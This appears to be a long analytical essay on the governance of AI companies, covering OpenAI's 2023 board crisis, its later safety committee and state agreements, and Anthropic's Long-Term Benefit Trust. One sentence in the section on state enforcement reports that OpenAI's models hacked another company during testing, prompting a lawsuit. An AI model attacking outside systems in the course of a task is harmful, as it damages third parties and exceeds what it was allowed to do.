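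This explanation fits the situation on Monday better than the situation on Friday. When the directors voted, the chief scientist was on their side and the chief technology officer had supplied much of their evidence. The board lost both of these well-placed allies over the weekend. By Sunday, according to Field, Murati was telling Nadella that she would not put her name to what was apparently the directors' statement defending their decision.

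Microsoft was not certain to side with Altman either. It mainly needed OpenAI to keep working, because it had what Nadella called a "massive dependency on OpenAI" in testimony that GeekWire reported. A new chief executive with a credible plan might have met that need.

### Silence and haste

Other critics blame how the directors carried out the dismissal. For *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, MacLellan (2023) interviewed corporate governance experts during the crisis. Evan Epstein, who teaches law, could not understand how the board was holding meetings that its chair did not know about. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor, said the Friday afternoon announcement left no time for conversations that might have reassured employees. By surprising all the investors, the directors also lost any chance of winning their support. Pozner thought the decision itself may have been right.

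Nadella's testimony supports this view. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* reports that he asked for the incidents behind the phrase "not consistently candid", got none, and described the affair as "amateur city". Murati testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Altman also criticised the handling of his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. All three had reasons to prefer this explanation. Nadella's company had billions of dollars at stake, Murati had to account for changing sides, and Altman had an interest in keeping attention on the board's conduct rather than his own.

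The directors' silence also left other people to explain the dismissal. OpenAI's chief operating officer ruled out malfeasance on Saturday, and on Sunday Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Casey Newton's Platformer column *OpenAI's alignment problem* argued that such statements all but exonerated Altman and that the board's silence made him the hero. The blogger Zvi agreed in *OpenAI #12* that the two sides had fought largely over the public narrative, although he thinks Altman's conduct merited dismissal.

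Toner feared that Altman would fight back if warned, which was a good reason for the board to keep its plan secret before the vote. It was a poor reason to stay silent afterwards, because Altman already knew and was talking to many people.

Newton himself doubted that better communication would have been enough. He wrote that the board "was never going to win a fight with him", because Altman was popular and ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought to OpenAI's employees. If Newton was right, the directors' mistakes made their defeat quicker and more embarrassing but did not cause it.

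### A case the directors could not prove

The directors may have said so little because they could prove little. Toner testified that she was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT on Twitter, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Directors who depend on the chief executive for information will find it hard to document that he misinforms them.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* shows how much room for doubt her examples left. Altman said that nobody expected much of ChatGPT, that he had discussed release plans with the board, and that the underlying model had been available for about eight months. By the post's reasoning, there was no clear misconduct unless the board had set a rule that he broke. OpenAI said that Altman held the startup fund in his own name for convenience and had no financial interest in it.

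The most serious example was Altman's alleged attempt to remove Toner. The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that he had told other directors McCauley wanted Toner gone. McCauley called this "absolutely false". The post describes the alleged attempt as important if true, but cites no documents to support it and leaves the question open.

A board does not need courtroom proof to dismiss someone. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner made a similar point in remarks quoted by Entrepreneur, calling it "completely unworkable" for a board meant to provide independent oversight to be unable to believe its chief executive. These are good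 arguments that the directors were entitled to act, but the directors also needed to persuade 700 employees.

Lack of information cannot explain all of the silence, because the directors did not use the information they had. They had Sutskever's memo, and they went through their reasons with Murati in detail that weekend. Six months later Toner listed several examples on a podcast, and the directors could have given Nadella at least one of them, because in November they already knew about most of the events involved.

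### The wrong tool

Newton also asked whether the directors could have resolved the dispute without firing Altman, given the billions of dollars at stake. They could have blocked a particular release, required regular reports from other executives, or removed Altman from the board while leaving him in charge of the company. Any of these would have given the staff less reason to revolt.

One reply is that the directors were about to lose their milder powers. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors until he controlled the board permanently. That majority required Sutskever to vote with Altman and Brockman. By the autumn Sutskever wanted Altman out, but his change of sides that Monday suggests that the independent directors could not count on him.

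A stronger reply is that a milder power would not have resolved the directors' complaint. They dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and a veto over one launch would not have changed that. A board that orders a safety review also needs someone to tell it truthfully whether the review took place. Independent inspectors or direct contact with the safety staff might have provided that information without a dismissal, but the directors would have had to arrange this under a chief executive who, on Toner's account, resisted oversight.

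### What the directors salvaged

The directors won concessions for agreeing to Altman's return, including an investigation and his absence from the new board. They also had some say over their replacements. Taylor and Summers later wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Altman's messages to Murati suggest that the directors had been considering a deal for some time. When she told him early on Monday that they would not have him back, he asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

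Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the aim of the dismissal was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". In the same interview, Fortune (2023) reported, she accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to reinstate Altman. The results were poor by her own standard. Altman was back on the board within four months, and Murati testified that the problems with his management continued after his return. Zilis, the former director, objected that the investigators never told the public what had really happened.

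According to Business Insider, Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal in a 2024 article for The Economist, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*. But they had given up on OpenAI's governance structure. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments must regulate. In a passage quoted by TIME (2024), they added that self-regulation will end up "unenforceable" without outside oversight.

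This conclusion is convenient for two people accused of bungling the job, since nobody could have succeeded if the structure was hopeless. But they had also seen firsthand how staff and investors responded to a board that acted against their interests.

### The directors' choice in numbers

A small bargaining model helps to show where these explanations conflict. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose the directors value OpenAI's mission at 100 under a new chief executive if everyone stays, and at 50 if Altman returns with concessions. If a share *s* of the organisation leaves, holding firm is worth:

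*100(1 − s)*

Holding firm was worth more than the 50 from settling only if *s*, the share of staff who would leave, was below one half. If the directors expected 5% to leave, the dismissal looked like a good decision, because holding firm would be worth 95. When 95% threatened to leave, holding firm was worth only 5.

Suppose the directors also have a narrow veto. Delaying one risky release is worth 60 to them and letting it go ahead is worth 40. If the delay drives away 2% of the staff, it is still worth 60 × 0.98, or 58.8, so the veto is worth using.

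| Decision | Share who leave | Value of holding firm | Value of giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | 5% | 95 | 50 |
| Dismiss the chief executive | 40% | 60 | 50 |
| Dismiss the chief executive | 95% | 5 | 50 |
| Delay one release | 2% | 58.8 | 40 |
| Delay one release | 40% | 36 | 40 |

With these numbers, the directors would have to abandon the veto if more than a third of the staff left, but would still go through with the dismissal if 40% left. The veto therefore comes out ahead because a delay is assumed to drive away only 2% of the staff and a dismissal 95%, not because it is a smaller power. This assumption is plausible, because after a delay people still have the same leader and colleagues, but a delay that put a large share sale at risk might drive away many more.

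The model assumes that everyone who threatens to leave will leave. If only half of the 95% had meant it, holding firm would have been worth 52.5, slightly more than settling. The directors could not find out how many meant it without risking the company, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat easy to believe.

It also assumes that an OpenAI with no staff is worth nothing to the mission. Toner evidently disagreed, since she told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. If a collapsed OpenAI is worth *c* to the directors, holding firm is worth *100(1 − s) + cs*. With 95% of staff gone, this exceeds 50 only if *c* is above about 47. Understanding AI argued that a collapse would shift power over AI to companies such as Microsoft and Google that might care even less about safety, which is a reason to put *c* much lower.

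Public reasons could have helped the directors by lowering *s*. To make holding firm worthwhile, they had to bring it from 95% to below 50% by persuading nearly half of those threatening to leave, or about 350 people. OpenAI had about 770 employees, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). The directors would not have had to persuade each person separately, because some employees signed only because they expected their colleagues to go. Each person who decided to stay would have made it easier for others to stay.

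The critics who say that the board lacked allies and those who say that it acted badly are both explaining why *s* was so high, but they disagree about whether the directors could have brought it below one half. Only those who blame the board's conduct think that they could have.

The explanation that dismissal was too large a power to use credibly mostly repeats the point about allies, because a threat to dismiss is credible whenever few people would leave over it. It does add that *s* varies with the decision, so a board with too few allies to remove a chief executive may have enough to delay a product. The board's lack of information is one reason it handled the dismissal badly, since directors who cannot prove their reasons are likely to hesitate before publishing them.

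Whether the board partly succeeded depends on what would have happened if it had done nothing. If leaving Altman in place without concessions was worth 40 to the directors, a settlement worth 50 left them 10 better off. But if the concessions soon lapsed and he came back stronger, his return may have been worth only 35, and they would have done better to leave him in place.

### Why ordinary boards survive a dismissal

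Boards of ordinary companies dismiss chief executives fairly often, and most of those companies carry on. These boards usually include major investors or at least have their support. Laurie Yoler, who has sat on the boards of more than 25 Silicon Valley companies, told MacLellan that a larger board with varied experience also copes better with big partners, worried employees and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's board was small and had lost experienced members such as Reid Hoffman.

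Jensen Huang's recent resignation from Nvidia suggests that giving reasons may matter less than having an orderly succession. Huang, who had led the chip company for 33 years, resigned with immediate effect on 12 November 2026. Nvidia gave no reason, according to 中国企业家杂志. It made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and began looking for a permanent successor. OpenAI's directors had also issued a vague statement and appointed a senior insider as interim chief. But Huang resigned, whereas Altman wanted his job back and OpenAI's interim chief spent the weekend helping him get it. It is too soon to know how Nvidia will fare.

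The most important difference between OpenAI's board and an ordinary one may be the purpose of the dismissal. An ordinary board usually removes a chief executive to make the company more valuable, so if it is right, employees who own shares gain, and so do the investors who must put in more money. OpenAI's board had a duty to put its mission ahead of profit. However well it prepared, the people whose cooperation it needed could lose a lot of money even if its decision was correct.

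Investors with seats on the board would have been allies, but they would also have had an interest in profit, which the founders had deliberately kept out. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor, told MacLellan that the nonprofit structure had suited OpenAI's strategy but that the pressure to make money from the technology was perhaps "just too great".

### Evidence that could settle the main dispute

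Almost everyone signed the letter, so the final count of signatures doesn't show whether the board lacked allies from the start or lost them through its conduct. The order in which people signed would be more useful. If employees with the most valuable shares signed first and those with few or none waited until near the end, money probably mattered more than the board's conduct.

Employees' private messages from Friday afternoon would also help distinguish between these explanations, because most employees then knew only that Altman had gone. If they already wanted him back, the board had little support to lose. If their anger grew as the directors kept refusing to explain, the board lost much of its support by staying silent.

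Murati's case comes closest to testing whether explaining the dismissal would have won support for it, because she heard the board's reasons in full and still campaigned for Altman's return. But she had supplied some of those reasons herself, so hearing them again told her little. According to 凤凰网科技, she said in June 2026 that she had acted because OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise. So her choice depended on what she expected everyone else to do, and they had not heard the reasons.

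Some evidence suggests that the board had potential supporters. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. But he was one senior researcher, and the directors would have needed the support of hundreds of employees. Researchers could anonymously survey those who signed the letter about whether they would have stayed if the board had published its evidence that Friday, although their answers would also reflect what they have learned since.

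## 2024 and 2025: a committee that can halt releases, backed by two attorneys general

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their most drastic power, firing the chief executive, but could not make the decision last. Over the next two years OpenAI gave a committee of the same nonprofit board a much narrower power, to hold back models it considers unsafe. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then made OpenAI promise to keep that power.

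### From recommendations to delays

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced that directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman would lead it, joined by five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Altman and his employees therefore held six of the nine seats, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Fortune (2024) suggested that Altman's role might attract scrutiny, given recent criticism of the company's approach to safety.

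The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety procedures. Its recommendations included replacing itself with an independent oversight committee. OpenAI agreed in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman ten months earlier. According to Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024), Altman left the committee, apparently to settle concerns about conflicts of interest.

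The new committee could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. But OpenAI said the committee held this authority "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether its four members could stop a launch if the other directors disagreed. A resolution that the board passed by unanimous written consent the day before the announcement may clarify this, but OpenAI has not published it. Since the consent was unanimous, Altman must have agreed to the resolution as a director. He may have wanted to reassure outsiders or expected the committee to cause him little trouble.

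### How the attorneys general got involved

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in areas such as health and education. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. OpenAI had a strong financial reason to restructure. Investors had put in $6.6 billion that autumn on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*.

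The two attorneys general could challenge the plan because OpenAI was a charity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in his state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers.

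In May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan and kept the nonprofit in control. Jennings's office credited "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) said its board had decided after consulting civic leaders and both offices. The change came after officials with legal power resisted the executives' published plan, which is good evidence that the officials made a difference. Former employees and campaigners who had pressed for the same thing also deserve some of the credit.

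The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation owned 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft owned roughly 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

### What OpenAI promised

Bonta's conditions appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October. Jennings issued a statement the next day with nearly the same conditions. The table lists the clauses of the California agreement that matter most for oversight.

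| Clause | Promise | Who could enforce it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation's board, by voting to replace directors |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | The Foundation, by suing as a shareholder or replacing directors; California, if the company drops the rule from its charter |
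| 9 | The SSC has a contractual approval right over the company's safety and security actions | The Foundation, by suing under the contract; California, if OpenAI fails to sign or keep the contract |
| 10 | The SSC's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers | The chair, by asking for access; California, if the company refuses |
| 11 | The SSC can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds permit it | The SSC, by ordering a halt; the Foundation or California, if the company defies it |
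| 13 | The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, without charge | The Foundation's board, which has the final say in a dispute |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board | California, by suing after the deadline |
| 18 | Directors and senior managers meet the attorney general's office regularly | California, by requesting meetings and information |
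| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain major changes | California, by going to court before the change takes effect |
| 24 | The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes | Either party, by suing |

Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the agreement. It gives employees, customers and campaigners no right to sue if they think OpenAI has broken it. They can complain to Bonta, as a coalition did in a letter described by the Economic Security Project.

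### Choosing the company's directors

The Foundation's power over the company's board comes from a special class of shares called Class N. While the Foundation holds them, the company also needs its written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or create other shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation's own board could give up the Class N shares. That would probably count as a change of control, which requires 21 days' notice to Bonta, but the agreement does not require his consent.

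Ordinary shareholders can't appoint directors, but they can remove them by a two-thirds vote. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign Not For Private Gain, warned that they could use this power to remove directors who cared too much about the mission. The campaign's authors include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups. The statement acknowledged the important limit that ordinary shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

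The division of shares makes such a vote even harder to win. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, the other owners hold 74% of the votes and need about 67%, so about nine in ten of their shares would have to back it. They would need Microsoft's support, because the rest of them hold only 47%. The Foundation's protection will shrink if OpenAI issues more shares and the Foundation's stake falls.

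### Approving and halting releases

Clause 9 requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. "Effective" could mean that the committee's consent is legally necessary, or only that the company will in practice wait for it. Under the agreement, the right should also match OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, but outsiders can't check what that practice was without the 2024 resolution.

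Clause 11 lets the committee go beyond the company's own safety rules. OpenAI sets risk thresholds that determine when a model needs more safeguards. If a new model scores below them but the committee suspects that the tests missed a danger, the committee can demand further safeguards or halt the release without showing that anyone broke a rule. This power is valuable because written thresholds cover only risks that someone anticipated.

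If executives released the model anyway, the Foundation could sue for breach of contract or replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss the executives. Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the agreement. The agreement sets no fines, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. A launch takes a day, so unless the court issued an emergency order, its ruling could come too late to prevent any harm. Schuett and colleagues had warned that a company that defies an outside board may face only a claim for breach of contract. OpenAI's executives would risk more, because the Foundation can also replace the company's directors.

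Directors of a PBC normally balance its public purpose against shareholders' profits. Clause 8 bars OpenAI's directors from considering profits at all on safety and security issues, and this covers everything SSC members do in that role. A shareholder who complained that a halted release had cost money would therefore have a weak case against the directors.

California would find this rule harder to enforce than the table may suggest. OpenAI promised to put the rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Bonta could easily show a breach if the company deleted it. If the directors kept the rule but quietly gave weight to profits, he would need evidence of their reasons. Another problem, according to Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, is that the mission, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", does not mention safety. The mission in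 OpenAI's earlier tax filings included the word "safely". The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles that includes long-term safety, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that these principles are not in the certificate of incorporation and so do not legally bind the company.

### Information and staff

In 2023 the independent directors depended on Altman for most of what they knew. Clause 10 gives the SSC's chair two other sources of information. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, though he can't vote, and he receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security.

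These rights stop executives from telling the company's board about a danger while keeping it from Kolter, but they do not help if executives keep it from both. The agreement does not require safety staff to report to the committee directly, although OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would have "regular engagement" with them.

Clause 13 could fill some of this gap, because it gives the Foundation access to the company's employees, research and AI models. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. But the clause does not mention the SSC or set a minimum number of staff, so the Foundation could comply while using all the help for its charitable work and giving the committee none.

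Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees. It recommended giving the committee full-time staff and outside experts to make it "more than a rubber stamp". Aghion and Tirole's model supports this concern. The committee could refuse consent until it saw test results, but it would need people able to verify them.

### What the states can do

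Under clause 18, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior managers every quarter. Bonta's staff can ask to meet the managers more often. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. The clause does not mention the SSC, so Bonta's staff could attend every scheduled meeting without hearing from the people who review new models.

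Clause 19 requires the Foundation to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a weakening of its own Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count until the Foundation has disclosed all the material facts. Bonta can also hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. These terms give him time to prepare a case and ask a judge to intervene, but they do not give him a veto.

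OpenAI can't withdraw from the agreement without California's written consent. Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had not omitted any material facts, and he reserved all his other legal rights. He used some of those rights in November 2026, when he sued the Foundation and the company after OpenAI's models hacked another company during testing. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

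Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, can also enforce the terms for the public. She secured the same powers for the committee, as well as advance notice of significant governance changes. If one attorney general lost interest or left office, the other could still act. But both are elected officials with many other duties, and neither has to enforce the terms on anyone else's behalf.

### What is new since 2023

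The attorneys general already had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023. The agreements add specific promises that the attorneys general can check and regular contact with the people who made those promises. In November 2023, staff and Microsoft pressured four directors into reversing Altman's dismissal in less than a week. Staff and Microsoft could still press the Foundation's directors to drop their objection to a release, but they could not force Bonta or Jennings to free OpenAI from its promises by threatening to leave.

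The committee can also hold back a model without putting the whole company at risk. Executives can respond by fixing the problem, whereas Altman's dismissal left them nothing to fix. If they don't want to wait, they must persuade the committee or openly break a contract.

The Foundation gave up a great deal of power in exchange. Its board used to control management of the whole business and could dismiss the chief executive directly. It now acts through the company's board on everything except safety and security. It also lost the right to govern artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit. The states can defend the committee's powers much more easily than they can make the committee use them. Not For Private Gain argued that, in principle, the states could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To prove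 that motive, they would need to know why the members agreed, so the campaign asked the states to require written records of the committee's decisions.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable mission. It considered the approval rights over safety and security the most important gain. It also welcomed the rule that directors must put the mission first on safety, but regretted that the rule did not cover other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

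Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board had tried to do so in 2023, but its defeat on balance supports his case.

OpenAI answered in *Built to benefit everyone* that the deal preserved "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Another article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Taylor, who chairs both boards, also praised the new structure and acknowledged that OpenAI had changed its plan in talks with the two states. OpenAI's claim to lead the industry is hard to judge while important terms remain secret.

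OpenAI must give the approval contract to Bonta, so he can check it, but nobody has to publish it. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had still revealed nothing about the contract's terms. The public also doesn't know what counts as "safety and security", which determines both when the committee's consent is necessary and when directors must ignore profits. Launching a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a military contract or OpenAI's testing of an unreleased model does. Clause 9 covers "model development and deployment", but releases are the only activity that clause 11 explicitly allows the committee to halt.

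When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Ebrahim found it hard to see how they might oversee themselves. If the company broke the approval contract, those seven would make up most of the board deciding whether the Foundation should sue it.

In *Our structure*, OpenAI defended the overlap between the two boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The concern is reasonable, since the independent directors of 2023 knew too little about the company, and people who sit on both boards hear its managers' reports. But these directors also share responsibility for the company's commercial success. The agreement requires them to attend annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own compliance chief helps provide.

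A second director serving only the Foundation would still leave a large majority of directors sitting on both boards. Delaware asked for at least two Foundation-only directors, including the SSC's chair, while California's text refers to a "current" director in addition to the chair. That could mean someone already on the board in October 2025 or anyone serving when the deadline arrived. According to the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI filled the seat in September 2026 with a newcomer, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC.

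Even a director who serves only the Foundation has a financial reason to favour releases. If a halted launch cut the company's value by 5%, the Foundation's stake would lose $6.5 billion on paper. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The directors can't keep the money, but it pays for the Foundation's charitable work, which they may believe serves the mission.

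The committee's greatest weakness may be that the Foundation's board chooses its members. The agreement names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring and does not protect him or his colleagues from removal. If the board decides by simple majority, five of the original eight directors could have replaced him, and Altman was one of the eight. The Foundation must tell Bonta before it materially changes the SSC's authority. Replacing a strict member with a more agreeable one would not change that authority, so the Foundation could probably do it without telling Bonta.

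## 2023 to 2026: Anthropic's trust and the power to choose directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no known right to stop a release, but it chooses most of the company's directors, and the trustees choose their own successors. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release, but the nonprofit's directors choose its members.

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and announced the finished version in 2023. Anthropic explained that company law gives only stockholders the right to elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors to put profit first. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may also weigh the public interest, but the public can't hold them to it. The founders thought AI might seriously harm people who had no dealings with the company, so they wanted most directors to answer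 to someone with a duty to consider those people.

### How the trust works

Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees must use their powers to pursue a stated aim, whereas most trusts hold property for particular beneficiaries. The aim is the same as the company's, to combine profit with the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's own outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest early account of the arrangement.

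The trust's power comes from Class T shares, which carry the right to elect and remove certain directors. These shares had almost no economic value at first and now have none, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The trust could initially elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. By 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats.

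The trust has places for five trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic and so lose nothing if the company delays a profitable model. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees now choose new ones after consulting the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. This is a stronger right than Axon's board had, but the trustees still need to know what to ask for.

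### From a trustee to a model release

Suppose the trustees believe a model due out next week is dangerous. They can advise the executives to hold it back. If the executives refuse, the trustees can appeal to the directors they chose, who would need a majority of the board to order a delay. If those directors also refuse, the trustees can replace them and hope the new ones act in time. The trustees can therefore delay a release only through the directors or the executives.

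The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Anthropic's registration statement, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic likewise said in 2023 that it expected the board to make the important decisions, while the trust could ensure that the company's leaders had reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first.

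*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The public documents seem to support this only indirectly. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's reading of the company's charter, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then try to stop the action through its directors. But the requirement itself provides only advance notice, and offering a model to customers may not count as transferring it.

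It is unclear whether a release needs the board's approval. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit rule requiring it. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust chose both, so it would have a more direct way to secure a halt if the committee could order one, but no published account describes such a power.

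The trust is therefore badly suited to stopping a particular launch at short notice, but better placed to influence many launches over several years, because the directors it picks supervise the chief executive and can decide how much evidence of safety they expect from him. That influence depends on the trustees choosing directors well, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

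### Who can overrule the trustees

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the right to elect most of the directors, the trustees could also agree on a change with them. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers call this power to overrule the trustees "a kind of failsafe" that protects the stockholders. Anthropic also justified the power by saying that the trust was an experiment and few people get such a design right the first time. But the company also wanted to stop anyone from dismantling the trust at a critical moment, so it compromised by requiring a larger supermajority as the trust gained power, since by then there would be more experience to draw on and more at stake.

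Critics replied that the failsafe might leave the trust powerless. If large stockholders can rewrite the trustees' powers, the trustees can't do anything that those stockholders strongly dislike. The stockholders may never have to vote, because trustees who expect to lose will avoid provoking a vote. This would be a case of anticipated reactions, with the overseers holding back rather than the executives. In 2023 Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority required, and some critics suspected that Amazon and Google held enough shares to reach it.

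*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 LessWrong post by one of these critics, found the company's charter somewhat reassuring. Changing the charter's rules on the trust required the votes of at least 75% of the board and a supermajority of stockholders. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so any two of the trust's directors could block a change.

Under *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders could reach the supermajority in either of two ways. One was to gather 85% of the general votes, excluding the trust's own shares. The other was to get agreement from the holders of 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares from an early funding round, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The 85% figure had been 75% until November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference site that checks its entries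 by machine. If so, Anthropic raised the threshold over time, as it had promised.

Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after it sold shares to the public in November 2026, but Zinner reports that their Class N shares have no vote on general matters, so the critics' fear about them now looks mistaken. They could still put pressure on the company in other ways. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing, and Google is one of its suppliers. The suppliers' contracts set conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used these terms to influence Anthropic's decisions.

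However, the charter does not seem to contain the failsafe. In the September 2026 version, loops found nothing that lets stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one requires the trustees' consent as well as a supermajority. The power to act without their consent is therefore probably in the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published by early October. Outsiders can't rule out that it sets a lower threshold than the charter.

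The lawyers also mention that the trust agreement lets Anthropic, or stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the trust's terms. Neither the minimum holding nor the required holding period is public. The 2024 post's author at first worried that this was a loophole, but an independent person explained that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. The only waiting period the post reports from the charter is the five days Anthropic must give the trust to intervene before a sale or transfer of shares that carry at least half of the votes.

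### Appointments and vacancies

Only one of the five founding trustees remains.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
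| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | After 2023 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysics | October 2026 | Still serving |

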